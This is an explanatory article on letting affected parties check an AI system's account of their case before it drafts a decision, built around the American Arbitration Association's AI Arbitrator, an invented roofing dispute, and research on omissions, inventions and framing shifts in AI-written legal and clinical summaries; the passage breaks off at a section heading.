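# Party-confirmation checkpoints in consequential AI decisions

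## What a party-confirmation checkpoint is

A party-confirmation checkpoint is a pause in an AI-assisted decision that lets the affected parties check the AI system's account of the case before the system drafts a conclusion. The affected parties are the people or organisations whose rights, money or health the decision will change. The system first reads the case papers and writes an account of what each side claims, which questions are in dispute and which evidence bears on them. The parties then confirm, correct or comment on this account, and the system drafts its conclusion. A human official may still have to sign the result.

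The decisions concerned matter greatly to the people they affect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a statute on automated decision-making, lists as "consequential" decisions that govern a person's access to education, work, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. Private disputes over money are not on that list, but they can matter just as much to the people in them. The AI Arbitrator, a service for construction cases, is a clear working example of the checkpoint in such disputes. Its launch notice, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes the parties as the "first level of human oversight". A client briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), gives the parties' motive, which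 is that they often feel the judge or arbitrator did not adequately understand their evidence or arguments.

### The account of the case

The parties confirm the account of the case, which has three parts. The claims are what each side asks for. The issues are the questions someone must answer to grant or refuse those claims. The evidence map links each document or fact to the claim or issue it bears on.

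None of this is a conclusion, but it can favor one side. "Did the roofer's work cause the leaks?" and "Did the owner give the roofer a fair chance to repair the leaks?" are both reasonable ways to frame an issue, but they favor different parties. The evidence map can also affect the outcome, because someone who decides the case issue by issue may overlook a document listed under the wrong heading.

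The distinction between describing a case and deciding it also matters legally. The Colorado statute excludes AI that only summarises or organises information for human review, provided the system produces no score, ranking, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome. An evidence map is a borderline case, because assigning a photograph to one issue rather than another is a kind of classification.

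At a party-confirmation checkpoint, an AI system writes a description of the case, and the parties check it before any findings are issued. Human tribunals followed this order, with people writing the description, long before AI systems could do so. In World Trade Organization disputes between governments, a panel sends the parties the descriptive part of its report for comment and later sends them an interim report for another round, according to a chart from WKO, the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber. A witness before Canadian parliamentarians described an investigation policy with the same order, in testimony on openparliament.ca. Both sides receive an identical draft containing basically all the evidence, so that there are "no surprises", and the investigator's findings appear only in the final report.

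### Three other places to put a check

Human sign-off is the most familiar alternative. An official, arbitrator or clinician who is not a party reviews the AI's finished output and approves, changes or rejects it. The Colorado statute defines "meaningful human review" as requiring a reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, is trained, considers the available relevant primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. In Britain, having such a reviewer affects which rules apply, because the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated only if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A party who confirms an account does not take the decision, so a checkpoint alone would probably not change that status.

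A decision-maker can also show the parties a draft decision. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about councils and care providers, does this in nearly every investigation. According to the Ombudsman's *Investigation Manual*, the investigator sends the parties a draft with the reasoning and likely result once there is enough evidence for a sound conclusion. Both sides may then comment on the evidence and the investigator's thinking. In Australia, the ACT Ombudsman's *Procedural fairness* factsheet describes a similar round of comment, after which the office may correct factual errors or material omissions in its draft report.

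Appeal comes after the decision. Philosophers of AI call it contestability, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. On that definition, contestability concerns decisions already made. Much of the new law on automated decisions gives people rights of this kind. British organisations that make significant, solely automated decisions about people must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Those duties took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from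 human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. In Colorado, the right to correct inaccurate personal data and seek human review also arises once there is an adverse outcome. That statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Neither set of rights requires anyone to show people an account of their case before the decision.

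### The roofer and the owner

An invented dispute illustrates the differences. A roofer claims $40,000 from a building's owner for three unpaid invoices: $22,000 for new shingles, $9,000 for flashing (the metal strips that seal a roof's joints) and $9,000 for replacing rotten boards. The owner counterclaims $15,000 for leaks. The owner's papers include a dated photograph, taken two weeks after the roofer finished, of water coming in beneath the new flashing.

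The AI's account contains two mistakes. It treats one $9,000 invoice as a copy of the other, and so puts the roofer's claim at $31,000. It also files the photograph under "Did the roofer finish the job?" when it belongs under "Did the roofer's work cause the leaks?"

Suppose both sides would prove everything they allege if the record were correct. The owner would then owe $25,000 ($40,000 less $15,000). With both mistakes, the counterclaim fails for lack of evidence and the owner owes $31,000, a figure that doesn't look odd.

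At a party-confirmation checkpoint the roofer will probably catch the merged invoices, because the account shows $31,000 where the roofer asked for $40,000. The owner will find it harder to spot the misplaced photograph. It does appear in the account, and only someone who reads the evidence map closely and sees why the heading matters will object to its place. There is also no draft decision yet to show that the heading is worth $15,000. Each side has a reason to keep quiet about the mistake that helps it. If only the roofer speaks up, the award rises to $40,000, and if only the owner does, it falls to $16,000. Both are further from the right answer than the uncorrected $31,000. Those results depend on the numbers chosen, but errors that hurt opposite sides can mask each other, and a checkpoint at which only one party reads carefully may make the outcome worse. The checkpoint also cannot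 catch a mistake that the AI has not made yet. If the system later misreads the contract's payment clause while drafting the award, the parties will have confirmed the account too early to notice.

In principle, human sign-off can correct all of these mistakes, because the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) let the human arbitrator approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft award. But the arbitrator has to notice a mistake before correcting it. To see that $9,000 is missing, the arbitrator has to compare the draft with the roofer's original filing. To catch the mistake about the photograph, the arbitrator has to open the exhibit and realise that it bears on a different question. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), a paper on how lawyers check such summaries, observes that omissions are hard to locate without a comprehensive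 list of the relevant facts. The owner remembers many of those facts, but the arbitrator has no first-hand knowledge of the roof.

Letting the parties comment on a draft decision would give the owner the strongest warning. Almost anyone who read that no evidence ties the leaks to the roofer's work would look for the photograph. The parties could also challenge the misreading of the payment clause. But by then the reasoning rests on the bad map, so someone has to redo it, and the decision-maker has a stated view to defend or abandon. The losing side also has a strong incentive to dispute the whole draft, which can make the one correction that matters hard to spot. And a change that helps one side has to go back to the other. Under the ombudsman's manual, an investigator who proposes to alter a financial remedy because of one party's comments must raise this with the other party before issuing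 the final decision.

How much an appeal could correct depends on its terms. Under the arbitration rules, the parties have ten business days after the award to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and the arbitrator cannot otherwise change the decision. The missing $9,000 might count as a calculation error, but an arbitrator could just as easily treat it as part of the decision on the claim. This process would not fix the problem with the photograph. A full appeal on the merits, where one exists, could correct everything, but only after months in which the wrong party may have held the money.

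### Whose confirmations researchers have watched

Researchers have rarely observed affected parties confirming an AI's account of their own case. Most evidence relevant to checkpoint design comes from people confirming other things for other reasons.

| Who confirms | What they know that the machine does not | What they stand to lose | How often the request comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to a dispute | What happened, what they filed and why they filed it | The claim itself: money, a benefit, a right | Once or a few times in a case, perhaps once in a lifetime |
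| Clinicians using decision support | What the patient said and how the patient looks, including things absent from the record | Professional standing and legal liability; the physical harm falls on the patient | Often many times in a shift |
| Users approving an AI agent's actions | What they wanted done, and which files or accounts matter to them | Their own data, money or time, or their employer's | Often many times in one session |

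The most obvious reason a result from one row may not apply to another is that people meet these checkpoints at different frequencies. Someone who lets an agent edit files may answer dozens of approval prompts (requests for permission to carry out an action or a plan) in an afternoon, and repetition alone could make them less attentive. The roofer sees only one account, so a high approval rate among agent users is weak evidence of how many roofers would approve an account without checking it properly. Seeing fewer cases doesn't necessarily make the roofer a better checker, though. A clinician who has seen several hundred alerts has some idea of what a bad one looks like, while a first-time litigant without a lawyer has none.

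They also confirm different things. Clinicians usually assess a recommendation, which they can compare with what they would have recommended. An agent's user reviews a proposed action, which at least has a visible purpose. Parties at a checkpoint review a description, and to test it they must go back to the papers and look for what it leaves out.

Unlike a clinician, a party has an opponent and may gain from an error. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer notices and reports. A clinician who notices an error will usually report it, since nobody in the room gains from the mistake. A roofer who spots the misfiled photograph has good reason to say nothing, so even a perfect measure of what people notice would overstate what parties report. Caseworkers in public administration, who sign off on machine output about other people's benefits, resemble clinicians more than parties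 in this respect.

Some findings should still carry over, because people in all three groups have to read fluent text, decide whether checking it against the source is worth the effort, and press a button that someone else designed. A finding about how a request's layout changes the way people read it is more likely to hold for the roofer than a finding about how often people press "approve".

### Three worries about the design

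The first danger is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without a check that could have led to refusal. The roofer, for example, sees the right names and a tidy chronology, and confirms the account. A related tendency is automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. If both parties confirm the account without reading it, its mistakes remain, and the arbitrator has less reason to examine it closely because both sides are on record as accepting it.

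Framing lock-in is the worry that an early account, once confirmed at the checkpoint, may limit what later reviewers consider, either through rules or through habit of mind. Suppose the owner discovers the misplaced photograph a week after confirming the evidence map. The reopening rule, which sets when a confirmed account can change, determines whether anyone may still move the photograph. Even a generous rule may not help much if the arbitrator has spent that week thinking about the case under the old headings.

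The remaining worry is manipulation, because whoever designs the account and the request for confirmation can steer people into agreement, even unintentionally. "The owner withheld payment" and "the owner withheld payment because the roof leaked" are both true of the same facts. A hurried owner who sees a large green button and a deadline on the screen may accept the shorter version, and the roofer can then cite it as a fact both sides agreed on.

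## How the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator asks parties to confirm

In arbitration, two sides take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, built the AI Arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. It trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. Mayer Brown describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. The AI's written account is unusually important because the parties argue only on paper, with no witnesses and no hearing at which to point out that the arbitrator has misunderstood an invoice.

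The system produces several texts during a case, and the parties see only some of them. The table follows the order in the rules and on the American Arbitration Association's web page, *AI Arbitrator*.

| Step | What the parties see and can do | What the human arbitrator sees and can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Both must agree to the process | Not yet appointed |
| Summaries of claims, exhibits and legal authority | The party that filed the papers can accept or edit the summaries | Receives them later |
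| Case narrative, key issues and timeline | Both sides can read them and comment | Reads them together with the comments |
| Issue analysis | Nothing | Edits the issues, reads the analysis and gives the AI feedback |
| Draft award | Nothing | Approves, edits or rewrites it |
| Final award | Both sides read it and can ask for clerical corrections | Signs it and rules on those requests |

### Agreeing to a "preliminary decision"

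Both sides must agree to this process. The claimant agrees when filing and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent then has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses but the contract provides for arbitration with the association, the case moves to the ordinary procedure and the claimant gets the $2,500 back. According to *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (National Law Review, 2026), a guide for businesses and their lawyers, a contract clause that merely names the association's rules doesn't opt anyone in.

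Under rule R-2(c) of the American Arbitration Association's AI Led Arbitration Rules, parties who choose the process consent to let the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision in the case". The human arbitrator then reviews that decision, revises it as needed, validates it and issues the award. The association's web page describes the tool more softly, as one that "does not make case decisions on its own" and mainly analyses and summarises. The two statements are compatible, since only the human can issue an award, but the rule better describes what the arbitrator receives. The draft contains an outcome and brief reasons, and it can also set damages, attorney's fees and the split of costs, so the arbitrator could issue it unchanged as a complete award.

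Both parties agree to all this before the AI summarises any documents. A party that later finds the summaries poor cannot take the case off the platform on its own. Under rule R-10, a case leaves the platform only if both parties agree, it involves more than two parties, or the association decides it is unsuitable.

The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory only. Until the summer of 2026, the filing form defaulted to a binding award. The American Arbitration Association reported the fix in its *Release Notes* that July, and users must now make the choice themselves.

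### Summaries that each party can edit

Once the respondent has agreed, the parties file their submissions in turn. The claimant has ten business days to file evidence and argument, the respondent has ten more to answer, and the claimant has another ten to reply. A respondent with a counterclaim then has ten business days to file a final reply. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authority in these submissions, and the party that filed them can accept or change each summary.

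The parties have more control at this step than at any other because they edit the text themselves instead of asking someone else to. In the roofing dispute, the roofer could use this step to restore the missing $9,000 invoice.

Editing also lets a party improve its case. The roofer might change "invoice for flashing" to "invoice for correctly installed flashing", which turns a description into an argument. The American Arbitration Association's rules mention only comments, not editing, so they set no limit on such edits. Parties can edit because the association built the platform that way, and it could presumably remove the feature without amending a rule.

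Under Rule R-6(c), the AI and the human arbitrator consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. A document that a party uploaded when the case began counts only if the party selects it again for its submission. If the owner attached the full roofing contract to the first filing but forgot to select it later, the contract would be missing from the case even though the AI's summary of the owner's exhibits was accurate. Comparing the summary with the submission would not reveal the omission.

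Under rule R-6(d), a case proceeds even if a party files nothing, but the American Arbitration Association closes it if the claimant makes no submission and there is no counterclaim. The platform organises whatever it has and flags the gaps for the arbitrator, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a January notice of software changes.

Rule R-6(f) reads, "The AI Arbitrator confirms each submission." This is the only use of "confirm" in the rule on submissions, and it describes something the AI Arbitrator does, not the parties. It probably means only that the AI Arbitrator acknowledges receiving the papers, since an earlier rule uses the word that way. It might also refer to the exchange over the editable summaries, but then the sentence would probably mention the parties.

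### One narrative, two sets of comments

The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the association's national roster to review its work. If a party objects, for example because of bias, the AI picks another.

The AI then combines both sides' papers into a narrative of the case, with a timeline and summaries of the claims, positions and key issues. Both parties can read all of it, but they can no longer change the text and can only send feedback for the human arbitrator to review. The restriction makes sense for a shared document, because the roofer and the owner might otherwise keep rewriting each other's sentences.

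The American Arbitration Association says in its June 2026 article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that this stage is meant to give the human arbitrator a clearer record. Its president, Bridget McCormack, has also argued that reflecting the parties' claims back to them makes them more willing to accept the outcome, according to the association's podcast summary *MAICON 2025 Highlights*.

The misfiled photograph is the important document for the owner at this stage. Since July 2026 the timeline has included fuller descriptions of dated evidence, with citations where they apply. The photograph may therefore appear on the right date with a correct description, but this would not show the owner that the AI has filed it under the wrong issue. Rule R-6(g) entitles the parties to summaries of "their claims, evidence, exhibits, and legal authority", but a summary of an exhibit need not state which issue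 the exhibit bears on. So the parties can check the claims closely and the issues in outline, but they may have to guess how the AI has matched the evidence to the issues.

Software faults can also disrupt the confirmation step. In July the American Arbitration Association listed two known faults it had not yet fixed. The case summary sometimes fails to appear after the parties have submitted their documents, and a page of case highlights sometimes wrongly states that the claimant filed no position statement. The association asks users who encounter either one to contact it so that it can make sure the arbitrator has everything. A claimant who saw the false statement would surely object, but a missing summary is worse for the checkpoint because the parties have nothing to check.

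### What only the arbitrator sees

After the parties have commented, the AI prepares summaries of the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit them. The AI then analyses each issue, receives the arbitrator's feedback on the analysis, and drafts an award. The next document the parties receive is the signed award. The American Arbitration Association tells them on its web page that they will not see the issue analyses or the draft.

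The arbitrator can edit the issues at this point, so the arbitrator may decide the case on a different list from the one the parties read. Suppose the narrative listed the issue as whether the roofer's work caused the leaks, and the owner was content with that. The arbitrator might reasonably add the issue of whether the owner gave the roofer a fair chance to repair them. No rule requires anyone to tell the owner about the addition, though the owner could have pointed to emails in the file in which the roofer refused to come back.

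Under Rule R-8(b), the award is due within five business days of the deadline for party feedback, and the association can extend this only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances". In that time the arbitrator has to read the comments, settle the issues, respond to the analysis, check the draft and sign. If a comment revealed that the narrative was badly wrong, it would have to be corrected in the same five days, with hardly any time to show the parties the new version and let them comment again.

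Before the July release, the software let arbitrators move on to the award amounts without completing the required feedback on key issues. It could also determine an award from an unfinished issue analysis. The American Arbitration Association has fixed both faults, which may have come up only in testing. Its list of known problems still includes a third fault, in which the issue analysis does not appear in some cases.

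We don't yet know whether arbitrators will review the drafts carefully. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 essay on the American Arbitration Association's website, acknowledges the fear of rubber-stamping, but its author prefers to believe that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few dozen cases, but arbitrators will no longer have that reason to be vigilant once the service becomes routine.

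The parties first see the reasoning when it is too late to dispute most of it. As the roofing example showed, rule R-8(c) then allows only corrections of slips in writing or arithmetic. A party has ten business days to request a correction, the other side has ten to respond, and the arbitrator has ten to decide, so correcting a typing error can take about six weeks. There is no procedure at this point for correcting a photograph placed under the wrong heading, so the feedback stage is the last opportunity to fix that kind of mistake.

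### "Validate" or "review and comment"

The American Arbitration Association describes the parties' role differently across its materials. In its launch notice, it described the parties as "validating" the AI's understanding of their submissions, with the human arbitrators taking over "once validated". In the short outline on its web page, the parties "validate or edit" the case narrative, while in the questions and answers further down the page, they give feedback on it. Rule R-6(g) gives them only "the opportunity" to "review and comment".

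Whether parties "validate" a summary or only have an opportunity to comment on it could matter in a dispute. If the roofer validates a summary that puts the claim at $31,000, an opponent could later hold the roofer to that figure. A party who was only given a chance to comment, and didn't, has not vouched for the summary. The rules' milder wording ought to prevail, because the parties agree to the rules and not to the website. However, rule R-1(a) reserves interpretation of the rules to the association, which wrote both texts.

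The rules also don't specify whether the arbitrator may treat the summary as agreed when a party gives no feedback. Rule R-6(d) covers a party that misses a submission or a reply, but no equivalent rule covers the feedback stage. The case will presumably continue, because the five-day period for the award runs from the feedback deadline whether or not anyone has responded.

No rule requires the AI to redo a summary that a party disputes. Rule R-3 allows the association or the human arbitrator to "review or direct the AI as needed", so either can order a new version. The arbitrator could also consider the objection but let the AI continue from the old text. According to the National Law Review, the arbitrator reads the summaries and comments together, then confirms the structure for the AI's legal analysis. On that description, an objection affects the analysis only to the extent that the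 arbitrator incorporates it.

The rules also have smaller gaps. They do not specify how long the feedback stage lasts, whether each side sees the other's comments, or whether the award must address them. Under rule R-1(b), the association or the human arbitrator decides anything the rules do not cover, so a party may learn the answer only in the middle of its own case. The parties can agree to pause the case for up to 30 days to sort out a disputed summary, but a party that gains from the mistake has no reason to agree.

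The National Law Review advises lawyers not to let their clients treat validation as a formality, which is sensible on either reading of the rules. A careful lawyer might also state in every set of comments that the client does not adopt any part of the summary it has not commented on.

### Launch, caseload and claimed savings

The association launched the service in November 2025 for construction cases between two parties. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the service had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. In May the National Law Review reported a $25,000 limit on claims, which would have excluded the roofer's $40,000 claim.

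By July the platform accepted only claims for money, and it did not offer binding arbitration in California. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the state's senate voted in January for a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The association's release notes do not link the California restriction to the bill.

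The American Arbitration Association said in its *2025 Annual Report* that it planned to add some commercial disputes during 2026. On its web page, it still claims savings only for two-party, documents-only construction cases. The February rules already cover every two-party dispute on the platform, so adding commercial cases would not require new rules.

No report of a first award seems to have appeared since March. The July release notes mention duplicate emails after a final award and awards with mismatched party names, but test cases could have produced these errors. Cases are confidential under rule R-9, so an award could have been issued without public notice. For scale, the association received 11,983 business-to-business cases of all kinds in 2025.

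The association claims that the AI Arbitrator resolves cases 20–25% faster than its traditional documents-only arbitration and costs at least 35% less. Both figures predate the service. A flyer from the American Arbitration Association (2025), dated 8 October, already advertised a saving of 35% or more. Five days later, the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed both figures to "early testing". The annual report also attributes a cost saving of 35–45% to early testing. The American Arbitration Association's current web page calls the same pre-launch figures "early results".

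These figures must have originally come from tests of some kind, because there were no completed cases to measure. The American Arbitration Association's video announcement *AI Arbitrator* mentions a pilot program in which arbitrators gave feedback on how the AI identified claims and evaluated evidence. A pilot like that can show how long an arbitrator takes to check a draft compared with writing one, but it is a much weaker guide to how long real opponents will take to read the summaries and argue over them. If the tests left out the parties' review, they omitted work that the new process adds.

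The association has also projected that reaching an award will take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, as Akin and Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026. These numbers do not fit the others well. Even the smallest saving the two ranges allow, from 60 days to 45, is 25%, and a fall from 60 to 30 would be 50%.

The projection is also hard to reconcile with the rules. If everyone uses the full time allowed, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the feedback stage. A counterclaim adds up to two more weeks. A case can finish in the projected 30 to 45 days only if the parties file well before their deadlines. Early filing has at least been worthwhile since July, when the platform began recalculating each due date from the day the previous stage ended.

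The 35–45% saving may refer only to fees, in which case the $2,500 price implies an ordinary fee of roughly $3,850 to $4,550. If it also covers what the parties pay their lawyers, the calculation should include the time those lawyers spend checking AI summaries.

The association's web page does not include the number of cases or awards, or how often parties correct summaries or arbitrators change drafts. Better evidence should not be difficult to collect, since the summaries, edits, comments and draft awards all pass through one platform. A published correction rate would help, but a low rate would be hard to interpret because it could result from either accurate summaries or inattentive parties.

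## Errors in an AI's account of a case

There seems to be no public count of mistakes in the AI Arbitrator's summaries. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who have checked court-file summaries and draft clinical notes written by language models. Most found that the models left out facts more often than they made things up.

### How a file becomes an account

A language model writes a few characters at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of its instructions, the case papers and the text so far. Nothing guarantees that a sentence matches the case papers. Developers usually get an account of a case by giving the model a form to fill in. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) includes the form used on Italian tax judgments. For each issue, the model had to write a question beginning with "Whether", list the relevant facts and legal sources, describe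 the judge's reasoning and add a summary. An account for a checkpoint needs similar fields, but the model has to fill them from the papers of two sides who disagree.

Suppose the owner in the roofing dispute sent the roofer this email:

> Water came in under the flashing on 14 May. The flashing looked loose to me, though the storm on the 12th may have lifted it. My tenant says your crew left early on the last day. I want $6,000 for the ruined ceiling and $9,000 to have the flashing redone, and I won't pay your invoices until this is settled.

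The model first extracts the claims and may merge two of them. For example, "The owner claims $15,000 for defective flashing" gives the right total but omits the ceiling. If the arbitrator then decides that the flashing only needs a few new nails, the owner may also lose the money for the ceiling.

Next, the model groups the claims into issues. It may correctly list whether the roofer's flashing was defective but omit whether the storm caused the leak, which may be the roofer's best defence. Piccioli and colleagues measured such omissions by having two tax law experts annotate 50 judgments. DeepSeek V3 found about 1.5 issues per judgment, while the experts found about two. About 93% of the model's issues were correct, but it found only 60–76% of the experts' issues. This may be partly because its instructions told it to expect "typically one or two" issues. Whoever writes such an instruction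 influences every later case, and a party reading the list of issues would not know about it. Finding the issues in a live dispute is probably harder, because in these finished judgments a judge had already set out the questions.

The model also summarises each document, and most other kinds of error can arise at this step.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What the email contains |
|---|---|---|
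| Invention | "The owner asked the roofer to return on 15 May." | No such request |
| Omission | "Water came in under the flashing, which looked loose." | The storm as another possible cause |
| Wrong attribution | "The owner saw the crew leave early." | The tenant's report |
| Lost qualification | "The flashing was loose." | The owner's impression that it looked loose |
| Changed emphasis | "The owner refuses to pay the invoices and alleges a leak." | The leak first, the refusal last |

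Errors similar to all of these occur in medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the conversation between clinician and patient. Two reported physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. One attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, and one recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. When a name was inaudible, the scribes sometimes invented one, in one case the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A form with a field for every fact may encourage such inventions.

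An AI may be especially likely to attribute statements to the wrong person in disputes, which always involve at least two parties. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. AI accounts also often seem to leave out how certain a claim is. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 consultations and found that clinicians often edited them to express how certain a diagnosis was.

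Finally, the model attaches evidence to issues. It might cite the email as the owner's admission that the storm caused the leak. The email is real and mentions the storm, but it doesn't support that claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the same defect in legal research, where a real citation can fail to justify the proposition it is attached to. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, classifies mismatches between facts and legal elements separately from fabricated facts, omitted facts and confused parties.

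### Court files and asylum interviews

The largest recent test on legal files is *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026). Twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, summarised the files of 100 American civil rights lawsuits. Another AI model then compared each summary with a legal expert's, using a 26-item checklist that included the parties, the filing date and the remedies sought.

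Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a recall of 55.3% and a precision of 66.6%. Its summaries therefore missed about 45% of the checklist details in the experts' versions, even though the prompt specified which items to cover. About a third of the details it included did not match the expert's summary. That third is better read as an upper limit on invented details, because a true detail that the expert left out also counts as a mismatch.

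Ten of the twelve models had precision at least ten points above recall. They most often missed things that appear in few files, such as settlements and related cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined checklist score was about 10% lower on the longest files than on the shortest. When models instead worked through the documents in chunks and extracted the items directly, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top models' summaries. So the models could find much of the missing material, but they left it out when writing a single summary. Newer models have replaced those in the test and probably miss less.

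In the British Home Office's 2024 pilots, an unnamed language model summarised asylum interviews for the caseworkers deciding the claims. Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The evaluation does not separate omissions from inventions. The designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple.

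EIN, a British immigration law website, has reported a legal opinion that criticizes the asylum tools for creating new text for the caseworker instead of just indexing the sources. The summary tool nevertheless went into regular use in April 2026. A member of parliament asked how the department would keep flawed summaries away from caseworkers. In reply, the minister cited general quality checks and the duty to read all the evidence, but did not mention specialists reading each summary first (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026).

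### Clinical notes

Errors can be measured better in clinical notes, because a recording or transcript shows what people said. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were a mix of real clinicians with actor patients, American clinic visits and scripted scenarios. One AI model proposed possible errors, two models from different developers tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12 others.

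Other studies used human judges throughout. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to assess 356 drafts of their own notes. The drafts date from 2024, but the physicians had been present at the visits. In a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite and describe as affiliated with a vendor, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged possible omissions that a search tool had picked out, ten for each of 25 AI summaries of hospital stays.

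| Study | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 15.4% of notes; 23.1% of confirmed errors | 29.3% of confirmed errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| *OmitEHR* | 24 of 25 summaries, confirmed by both clinicians | Not measured |

In another third of the errors in the scribe audit, the note covered the right subject but got it wrong, for example by halving a dose of paracetamol. Inventions can be riskier than omissions even when there are fewer of them. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated 9 of the 41 inventions as a serious or imminent risk, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions.

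The omission rates range from about one note in six to nearly every summary, largely because the studies looked for different things with different amounts of effort. To measure how much the standard for counting an error matters, Fox and colleagues had one model review 1,295 of their possible errors again under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject any error the model could defensibly refute, and the lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model accepted 9.3% of the errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

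The choice of standard matters especially for text placed under the wrong heading, the clinical equivalent of the misfiled photograph in the roofing dispute. The strict panel accepted 4.3% of these errors, and the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. An arbitrator who asks whether the account is defensible may therefore see no error where the owner sees one worth $15,000. Experts also disagree about omissions. In *OmitEHR*, at least one of the two clinicians considered 141 of the proposed omissions meaningful, but they agreed on only 71.

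People writing the account themselves would make mistakes too. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the first collection.

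### Changes of tone and emphasis

An account can be accurate in every sentence and still favor one side. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how four small or older models summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's for 14.5–34.5% of reviews and 21.9–26.2% of interviews, depending on the model. Most changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare.

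One reviewer in the study praised a tablet's apps, speed and looks before returning it for lack of storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary contained nothing false, but it kept the complaints and reduced the praise to half a sentence, and the sentiment label went from neutral to negative. Telling a model not to alter the sentiment hardly helped. For one Llama model, the instruction cut the rate of sentiment changes from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews but raised it from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews.

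The order and repetition of material can also affect what an AI summary emphasizes. The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), found that summaries favored the early part of the source in 10.12% of cases. If current models do the same, the claimant may gain an advantage by filing first. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews, because fake reviews resemble one another and the system looks for common themes. A party who makes the same complaint in ten emails might similarly gain an advantage over an opponent who relies on one clause of the contract.

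Human writers emphasize some details over others too, but some models may do so more often. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries from 27 systems and found framing more often in those from several large language models than in the human-written baselines.

The San Diego researchers also tested whether the changes affect readers by having 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the originals. Because the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of framing, the experiment shows that a change of tone can alter a decision, but not how often ordinary summaries do so.

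The asylum pilots showed no such effect. When the Home Office checked a sample of decisions, a similar proportion passed whether or not the caseworker had used a summary. However, specialists had already removed the worst summaries, and the caseworkers had the full transcripts. This kind of check could also miss a shift in tone that moved close cases from one acceptable outcome to another.

### What a reader can see on the page

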